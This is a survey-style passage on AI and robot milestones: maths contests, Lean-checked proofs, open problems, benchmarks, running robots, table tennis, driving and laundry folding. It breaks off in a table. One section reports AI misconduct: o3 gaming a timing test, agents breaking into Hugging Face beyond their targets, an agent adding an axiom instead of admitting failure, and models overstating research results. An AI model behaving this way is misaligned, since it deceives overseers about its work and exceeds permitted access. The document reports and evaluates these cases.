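The first stage of training needs no labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. The model reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. If the passage begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, its error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the error falls to about 0.11. The text includes exam questions with their answers, and programs with explanations, so learning to predict it also makes the model better at many tasks. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions.

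A model trained only to predict text also imitates people's mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correct answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets the right answer 4 times. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. One common method weights each attempt by its distance from the average, so it makes the right solutions more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

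In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in *DeepSeek-R1*. One of its models had no human solutions to copy and learned mainly from a program that compared its final answers with the correct ones. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also grew longer during training, because the model succeeded more often when it checked its steps and tried other approaches. OpenAI had used similar training to teach o1, which passed the experts' score on GPQA in 2024, to reason at length.

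Making many attempts is another way to use computing time on a question. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 attempts it is 99%. But something has to pick out the right attempt. One method is to take the most common answer, which raised o1-preview's score on GPQA Diamond by five points. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. When only one attempt in a hundred is right, the method fails and the model needs a checker.

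### What a proof checker adds

A program that checks only final answers gives full credit for bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad, which asks for complete proofs. One model earned about a quarter of the points and the others less than 5%, although several had done well on the AIME.

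The programming language Lean can check the reasoning too. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove software correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. A theorem in Lean is a precise statement, and a proof is a program. A small core of Lean's code checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

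Because Lean can check proofs automatically, mathematics is unusually suited to reinforcement learning and repeated attempts. The model can't get credit by guessing, nobody has to read its failures, and each attempt takes only computing time. Lean plays much the same part as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, since both decide the result without a person. Google DeepMind used AlphaZero's method with Lean to train AlphaProof. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

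Formal proofs also have to state many steps that a human reader would take for granted. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. If a 100-line argument takes 2,000 lines in Lean, the factor is 20.

Lean's own code can have mistakes as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses, but he sees no sign that this is happening. By 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the question that mathematicians had in mind.

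### Contests for students

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Olympiad officials marked Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The models surpassed the typical contestant but not the best ones, although Binder describes the result as matching the world's best high-school students. Of the 630 contestants, 67 won gold, and five of those had full marks.

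Programming contests also check answers automatically, by running each submitted program on hidden test cases. At the 2024 Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 finished in the middle of the field under the contestants' submission limit. In September 2025, at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, a system from OpenAI solved all 12 problems in the five hours allowed. The best human team solved 11 and Google's model solved 10. OpenAI's system needed only one submission for each of 11 problems and nine for the hardest. The human teams could also resubmit, so the system beat the best student teams under nearly the same conditions.

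The Putnam, a six-hour mathematics contest for undergraduates, has 12 problems worth 10 points each. On 6 December 2025, 4,335 students took it. The top score was 110, the average was about 10 and the median was 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). AxiomProver, a system by the startup Axiom, received the problems from an official proctor after each half began, and had to write every proof in Lean. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four within days.

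Eight complete solutions would earn 80 points, far above the median, but AxiomProver did not beat the best student within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists between 43 and 354 minutes for each of the eight problems, nearly 22 hours in total. The comparison is rough because students can earn part of the marks for an unfinished solution and don't have to spell out every routine step, while AxiomProver could work on several problems at once.

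Axiom's mathematicians also solved the problems themselves and compared their experience with the prover's.

| Problem | The mathematicians' experience | Lines of Lean | Prover's time | Solved in exam time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, bounds on a sine curve | Clear from a graph | 556 | 185 minutes | Yes |
| A5, counting arrangements of numbers | A couple of paragraphs | 2,054 | 518 minutes | No |
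| A6, divisibility in a sequence | Defeated almost all of them | 588 | 259 minutes | No |
| B1, colouring the points of a plane | Seemed out of the prover's reach | 1,386 | 270 minutes | Yes |
| B4, a grid of whole numbers | Best explained with one picture | 1,061 | 112 minutes | No |

The contrast is sharpest between A5 and A6. A6 defines a sequence by b₀ = 0 and bₙ₊₁ = 2bₙ² + bₙ + 1, which gives 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776 and so on. Contestants had to show that for every positive integer k, the term numbered 2ᵏ⁺¹ minus twice the term numbered 2ᵏ is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by the next power of 2. For k = 1, this is 2776 − 8 = 2768, which is 16 times the odd number 173. One of Axiom's mathematicians had the right idea for a general proof but couldn't finish it. The prover completed a proof in about a quarter as many lines as it needed for A5, whose solution the mathematicians found natural.

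Some of the work in A5 came from Lean rather than the mathematics, because every small exception has to be handled separately. The label "easy" also reflects the judgement of a few experts at one company. Putnam problems usually get harder through each half of the exam, so many students would probably have found A5 difficult.

The prover solved A4 with a geometric idea rather than patience. The problem places 2,025 square matrices in a circle and asks how small they can be if two different matrices give the same product in either order exactly when they are neighbours. The mathematicians tried algebra and found constructions for up to ten matrices. The prover represented each matrix as a projection onto a line. Two different projections of this kind give the same product in either order exactly when their lines are perpendicular, so the prover needed only 2,025 lines in three-dimensional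 space, with only neighbouring lines perpendicular.

A month later, general-purpose models also reached 12 of 12. In *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Liu (2026) announced a system built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, without special training for Lean. Joseph Myers, a contributor to the discussion, asked whether people had chosen its settings after seeing the problems, which would make the result partly human. Liu replied that the team had only calculated the budgets afterwards and that the agent itself had decided how to divide up problem A5. But the problems had been public for weeks, which makes this result weaker evidence than AxiomProver's eight solutions on the day of the competition.

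### Research-level questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, wrote based on weeks of their own research. A program can check each answer. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI released the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report.

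The two scores come from slightly different tests. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI had models look for suspect problems and mathematicians review them, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. These changes can't explain most of the rise. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved about 42 of the remaining 43 problems, so even if it had failed all seven removed problems, it would have scored 84% on a set of 50.

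Some of the earlier successes relied on shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem that no model had solved, said that models used to find numerical ways around the intended mathematics, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Tier 4 also doesn't give a clear milestone, because its problems come from many specialities and no mathematician could be expected to solve them all.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks for written proofs, which people have to mark. Its first test, in February 2026, gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In the second, the best model got six or seven of ten right (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). For the third, in October, 30 experts marked anonymous solutions to ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages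 long. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while a system that called Astra many times solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). A system based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made major errors in every answer.

The organisers took marks off for wrong answers, so entrants had a reason to leave a question blank. The reviewers considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. These results show that the models can also write proofs that no program marks. However, each system had 24 hours and no people entered, so the results don't show how mathematicians would have done on the same problems.

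### Open problems

In May 2026 an AI model produced what Quanta Magazine judged to be the first historically significant proof by AI. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on its result within weeks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August.

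On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. The results fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports average use of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

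One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A standard method guarantees about 88% of the largest possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is also NP-hard.

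The proof has a Lean certificate, but nobody understood it when it came out. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help and its central construction completely new (quoted by her husband, Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Three other computer scientists had hurried to publish their own progress before the rumoured proof appeared (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

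In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. An n-by-n grid has n! products to combine, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The result shows that the permanent has no such shortcut for programs that only add and multiply.

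Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, which equals 2 raised to k log n. Aaronson (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026) notes that both companies' proofs end with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list. Both proofs have Lean versions.

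The larger question behind this one is whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains that a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient method, including every possible neural network. The methods for VP ≠ VNP don't do this, because they apply only to calculations built from addition and multiplication.

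Published solutions give a one-sided picture because developers choose what to announce. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that most such evidence omits the failures, the cost and the human help. Their own benchmark fixes the conditions in advance, giving each model 68 open Erdős problems to prove or disprove in Lean, with no human guidance and at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

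The low score doesn't contradict the October release, because OpenAI used a stronger internal model, chose different problems and didn't require a Lean proof. No group of mathematicians could settle hundreds of open problems at three hours each, so by October 2026 machines had surpassed people at solving some kinds of well-posed open problem. That milestone doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on or explaining the proofs so that others can build on them.

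### Leaked answers and misleading scores

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers in its training text. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs of this for the 2024 AIME, where models did better than their results on newer contests would suggest. Leaks may also have inflated high scores on other tests that have long been public, including the most recent scores on GPQA. They can't explain the first passes at the 2025 olympiad and the ICPC finals, or AxiomProver's eight Putnam solutions, because those problems were new.

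A model cannot have memorised a new theorem, but someone has to check that the theorem is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found solutions that were already published. The literature search was useful, but it was not a milestone in mathematics.

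Unpublished work can raise the same question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked about training. OpenAI says that rumours of a solution prompted its attempt, and that its agents took about 88 hours. The dispute affects who deserves credit for the ideas and how far the model worked alone, but not whether the proof is correct.

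The same result shows that a valid proof can leave unanswered the question most experts cared about. The problem asks whether the equations can break down by making a fluid move infinitely fast. Its official wording allows the solver to add an outside force, although most experts were interested in fluids without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof relies on a contrived force, and that three mathematicians soon showed that the breakdown disappears without it. The proof settles the prize problem as written but leaves the case without a force open. Lean can't detect this kind of shortcut, because it checks a proof only against the statement it receives.

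Agents that can run programs have more ways to score without doing the task. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, that OpenAI's o3 had exploited scoring flaws in about 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks. In one case it changed how the test measured time instead of making a program faster. Earlier agents had outscored experts on these same tasks in two-hour comparisons, and those results can be trusted only if someone checks what the agents did. The same applies to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts.

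A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After a brief investigation, METR (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but one test can't show that a model will respect limits in every situation.

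Proof checkers are harder to fool in this way. When a Lean user tried Numina's agent on a theorem that was probably false as stated, the agent added an assumption, called an axiom, instead of reporting that it had failed. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so a reader can find an added assumption without following the argument.

### Tasks without a cheap marker

Language models can surpass experts at persuasion, a task that no program can mark directly. Researchers have to measure what people believe or do after a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The donations make this a strong milestone because the systems had to change what people did with their money, not just produce text that sounded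 convincing.

Researchers can check a new method for training AI by measuring how much it improves a model, but each attempt requires an expensive experiment. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to match a recent human method that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully matching the method, but they already knew of it, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods. The test also covered only one method, which is a narrow basis for judging AI research as a whole.

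Judgments about which research is worth doing are harder to check, because the outcome may take years to become clear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, and used experts' opinions as the answers. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was clearly behind people, and its score was only slightly above the range that guessing could plausibly produce.

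Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. The test used too few pairs to show that models are getting worse. But the experts still judge research proposals better than these models do, even though the models are much newer than those that won olympiad gold in 2025.

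## Robots and physical skills

A race is as easy to mark as a mathematics problem with a single answer, because a stopwatch measures the result. But a language model can attempt a problem thousands of times in an afternoon, while a robot must make each attempt in real time and may break when it falls. Engineers therefore train robots mostly in simulation, where falls do no damage, or on recordings of people doing the task.

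### Practice in simulation

A simulator calculates how a robot's body and the objects around it would move from one instant to the next. A neural network, called a policy, receives the simulated sensor readings and sets the motors many times a second. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make rewarded behavior more likely, with rewards given for things like distance covered without falling.

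Any error in the simulator becomes an error in the policy. Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it stops on a target. A puck that leaves the robot's hand at one metre per second slides about 25 cm if the coefficient of friction is 0.20, but only 20 cm if it is 0.25. A policy trained on the first surface will leave the puck about 5 cm short of the target on the second.

The usual remedy is to vary the friction, the masses and the delay between sensing and moving from one simulated attempt to the next. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm this way to push a puck. No single push worked every time, so the policy had to learn to watch the puck and correct its course. It worked on the real arm, while a policy trained without the variation did not.

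Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, had the same problem with its serves, as Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains. At first the team searched for good serves using one simulated toss of the ball, and many of those serves failed on the real robot. When the team simulated a range of tosses, far fewer failed. The team also used match data to correct the simulator's equations for the ball's flight and its bounce off the table and racket.

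Training in simulation requires a reward that a program can calculate and a simulator that is close enough to reality. Both are easier to provide for a rigid body on hard ground than for cloth, which changes shape wherever the robot touches it. In *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a robot in simulation to open out crumpled clothes by spinning them, which is only the step before folding. The robot succeeded 75.6% of the time with real garments it had never handled.

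### Learning from demonstrations

Engineers rely more on imitation to teach robots to handle objects, because it is hard to write a formula that rewards a neatly folded shirt. People steer the robot's arms through the task or record their own movements, and engineers use supervised learning to train a policy that reproduces these demonstrations. Many recent policies start from a network already trained to connect pictures with language, which lets them follow an instruction such as "put the apple in the drawer".

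This method needs many hours of human work, and it fails when the robot gets into a situation that nobody demonstrated. A small slip leaves the shirt in an unfamiliar position, where the next movement is more likely to go wrong too. If a task takes 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of an error the robot can't recover from, the robot will finish only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries help a robot learn, but they also teach it to hesitate. *WARP-RM* (2026) tests a way of choosing what to learn from such recordings. Its most efficient set of T-shirt demonstrations contains only folds of up to 60 seconds, while its least strict set allows up to 120 seconds and includes more fumbling by the human operators.

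Teams often combine the two methods. 北京日报's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026) describes students at Tsinghua University who taught a humanoid robot table tennis in under a month. They trained it with simulated practice, recordings of their own movements and adjustments on the real robot. Some of them played against it for six or seven hours a day. The robot won its group at a robot tournament but missed the semi-finals.

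### Running

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 six weeks earlier. The winning robot in 2025 took 2:40:42, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), and only six of that year's 21 robots finished.

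Robots and people followed the same route in separate lanes. Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, steered itself. A second Honor robot, under remote control, was faster, at 48:19. But The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) explains that the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which made its official time about 57:59. Lightning hit a barricade near the end and fell, and people had to help it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The fall hardly weakens the milestone, because Lightning still finished almost seven minutes faster than the human record.

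At Lightning's average pace, 5 km takes about 11:57. The human records are 12:35 on the track, set by Joshua Cheptegei in 2020, and 12:49 on the road, set by Berihu Aregawi in 2021. Robots had therefore very probably also passed people at 5 km, a distance that surveys of AI researchers had asked about.

In August, the robot Tiangong Ultra beat three more human records at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026).

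| Distance | Fastest robot | Human record | Robot's average speed | Person's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.6 | 3:26.0 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The robot's lead is largest at 1,500 m because people slow down much more over that distance than the robot did. Carveth reported in *Humanoid Robots Go Head-to-Head in First-Ever 1,500m Race* that the best robot had needed 6:34 a year earlier. A robot at the Games also jumped 2.88 m high, above the human record of 2.45 m, but it jumped from a standing start and the person from a run, so these are different events.

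Much of the gain came from the design of the machines' bodies. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst, told Live Science that the designers had removed wrists, hands and many other joints to save weight. The sprinters could not stop without crashing, and without hands they could not pass a relay baton. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) describes staff putting out fires and carrying almost all the runners away on stretchers. Wheeled machines have outrun people for more than a century, so the only change in 2026 was that machines could do it on two legs.

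### Drones and table tennis

In drone racing, pilots fly small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) raced a self-flying drone called Swift against three champion pilots, including a former world champion. The pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift had practised in a simulator that the team corrected with data from real flights.

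Swift won 15 of 25 races. That is only one standard error better than an even split, so its fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human one, is stronger evidence that it surpassed the pilots. It also had advantages over them, including a motion sensor and a reaction time of about 40 milliseconds, compared with their 220. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. Human pilots can often keep flying after a collision, but Swift had no training in recovering from one.

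In table tennis, the opponent chooses where the ball goes, so a robot has no fixed course to follow. By 2024 a Google DeepMind robot had reached amateur level, which *HITTER* (2025) attributes to layered control and training in simulation that carried over to the physical robot. Walia (2026) reports that in April 2025 the robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained for over ten years, but lost both its matches against professionals.

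Between February and April 2026, after more training and with stronger motors, Ace beat seven of eight professionals in at least one match. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) gives the result as eight of nine, probably because one player took part in two sessions. Table tennis robots went from amateur to professional level in about two years, far faster than machines did in chess or Go.

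Ace did better against professional women than against professional men. The four women had all reached the world's top 200, and one, Miu Hirano, had been ranked fifth. Ace won every match in four of its five sessions with them and 75% in the other. Against the four men, whose best rankings were between 99th and 296th, it won all its matches in one session, half in another, a third in another and none in the remaining one. Hirano guessed that it could reach the women's top ten but only about 50th among men.

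The matches followed official rules, except that the players did not change ends and could not enter the robot's side. Five of the nine sessions had no outside umpires. Every opponent was playing Ace for the first time, which matters because people found ways to beat OpenAI Five and KataGo after studying them. Ace has surpassed the professional women it faced under those conditions, but not the best players in the world.

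Ace is an arm on a sliding base, designed only for table tennis. Humanoid robots are further behind. The humanoids at the August Games had no cameras of their own and relied on ten high-speed cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

### Driving

Researchers compare the safety of self-driving cars and human drivers by their crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers Waymo taxis operating in four US areas with nobody at the wheel. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. Because such crashes are rare, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 99%.

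The human baseline here is the ordinary driver, and it includes people who were drunk, tired or in old cars. In a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while average drivers would have led to about 26. The study partly corrected for the weak baseline by also comparing Waymo's cars with the newest human-driven cars, which have their own safety aids. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims.

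Waymo's staff took part in both studies, and the cars drove only in areas that the company had mapped in detail. There is strong evidence that the cars are safer than typical drivers in those areas. It doesn't show that they are safer than a careful professional, or that they could drive safely on an unmapped road in snow.

### Handling objects

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, pooled 395,092 trials by 44 policies on four benchmarks of handling objects, all of them in simulation. The policies dated from December 2022 to October 2026. Few had taken the same tests, so the researchers used those that had taken several to put every policy and every task on one scale, similar to chess ratings. Apart from an adjustment for how well each policy suits each benchmark, the rule is:

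odds of success = 10^((capability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A policy rated 400 points above a task has 10-to-1 odds of succeeding at it, or a 91% chance. The best policy of October 2026 is rated 2,078, compared with 1,578 for the best of 2022. This 500-point difference makes its odds of success on any task about 18 times as high.

The researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best policy can expect to score at least 50% on nine tenths of its tasks.

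| Benchmark | Released | Time until saturated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | At most 12 months |
| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | 7 months with one robot, 21 with another |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | June 2025 | Already saturated at release |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | June 2025 | 16 months |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | Not yet |

On RoboDojo, the best policy reached the 50% mark on 44% of the tasks, with an average score of 42%. Four months earlier, the best policy had reached that mark on 11% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, a general language model, later averaged 65%, but the researchers did not have its results for each task and so could not place it on the scale. The 44% therefore probably understates what machines could do by the end of November.

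None of the 44 policies competed against people, so a saturated benchmark is not a milestone. The threshold is also low by household standards, since a policy can meet it while failing about half the time. A high score on one benchmark does not always carry over to another. One policy succeeded in 97% of its LIBERO trials but ranked 38th of 44 overall because it did much worse on RoboDojo.

Variety hurts these policies most. When RoboTwin 2.0 varied the scene around a task, a policy that would have scored 50% would typically score only 8%. Yang and colleagues could compare 69 tasks across three benchmarks, and varying the scene made every one of them harder.

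Real robots face further difficulties, such as imprecise motors and unreliable sensors, and *RoboDojo* (2026) tests these separately with 18 physical tasks. Tests in real homes still make the tasks easier in many ways. In one from *RoboColosseum* (2026), a robot has 150 seconds to put a T-shirt and a pair of trousers into a washing machine. The clothes lie separately on a nearby table, the drum is empty and the lid is already open.

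### Folding laundry

Laundry is the household task with the best record of progress. In 2022 a two-armed system called SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier robots (MPR News, 2022). By September 2026 the company XYZ had cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to 25, with 96% success (Financial News, *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds*, 2026).

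Time per garment overstates the speed of a robot that sometimes fails, so *WARP-RM* measures successful folds per hour and counts each failure as four minutes. A robot that folds 18 of 20 shirts in a minute each and fails on the other two would take 26 minutes by this count, which is about 42 successful folds an hour. Ignoring the failures would give a rate of 60.

The clearest comparison with people comes from a French industrial laundry, where a robot by Gobano Robotics folded white towels for 18 hours. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a success rate of 99.5% and 68% of a human worker's output per hour. Over the whole shift, the robot did as much as a person would in about 12 hours, which is more than most people work in a day. However, towels are perhaps the easiest laundry to fold.

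Homes are less uniform. In the autumn of 2026, the company Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes that were new to it, where it handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. This is impressive evidence that folding can carry over to new homes, but the figure measures independence, not speed or neatness, so it doesn't show how close Memo is to folding as well as a person.

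Folding is also only one part of doing laundry. The roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026) that no robot could reliably do all of it, from sorting and washing to hanging and ironing. *χ₀* (2026), which tests robots on clothes, rates flattening and folding a T-shirt as its easy task and hanging up a collared shirt as its hard one.

### Known courses and changing objects

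Fung says the gap exists because a track is predictable and its finish line is fixed, while a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel. The record mostly fits this explanation. Machines surpassed the best people at racing over a known course, in the air in 2023 and on foot in 2026, but they have yet to match an ordinary person at handling a basket of mixed laundry.

Driving fits this pattern less well. City streets vary at least as much as living rooms, yet self-driving cars became safer than typical drivers before any robot could outrun a person. But a car only has to touch the road. Ace likewise copes with widely varied shots, but it touches only a ball of standard size and weight, and only for an instant. Variety seems hardest for robots when they have to grip and move the objects that vary, because every touch changes the problem and simulators are least reliable at modeling such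 contact.

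## Whether simpler methods came first

The idea that machines' early successes came from simple methods combines two claims. The first is that machines surpassed people earliest at tasks where a simple method was enough, and that later milestones needed more complicated methods. The second is that, within a given task, the first program to beat people was simpler than its successors. Either claim could be true without the other, and both depend on what "simple" means.

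### Four measures of simplicity

A method might count as simple because it contains little hand-written knowledge, has a short program, needs little computing power, or handles many tasks without redesign. These measures can rank methods differently, as they do for Deep Blue and AlphaZero.

| Measure | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaZero (2017) | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written knowledge | About 8,000 features, openings chosen by grandmasters | The rules of the game | AlphaZero |
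| Length | Code and chip designs for all those features | Short code, over 20 million learned weights | AlphaZero, if weights don't count |
| Computing power | 200 million positions per second during play | About 10²⁰ operations in training | Deep Blue |
| Range of tasks | Chess | Chess, Go and shogi | AlphaZero |

Length is the hardest measure of simplicity to judge, because it depends on whether a program's learned weights are counted along with its code. DeepMind's published outline of AlphaZero's code is only a few hundred lines long, and a programmer could read it in an afternoon, but nobody could learn how the program plays by reading its weights.

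AlphaZero used far more computing power than Deep Blue. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaZero's training took 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. It has no figure for Deep Blue, which did most of its computing during games. But if Deep Blue needed 10,000 operations to score a position, which is probably an overestimate, it would have had to search nonstop for 21 months at 200 million positions per second to match AlphaZero's training.

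### Twenty-two milestones in order

The next table lists milestones from the earlier sections. It leaves out ties, such as the 2016 result on transcribing telephone calls, doubtful wins, such as the 1979 backgammon match, and self-driving cars, which combine too many methods to fit under one heading. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimate of the number of operations used in training, where available.

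| Year | Task | People surpassed | Method | Shortcut or blind spot found later | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Predicting results of electroshock therapy | Psychiatric staff | Fixed formula | No | – |
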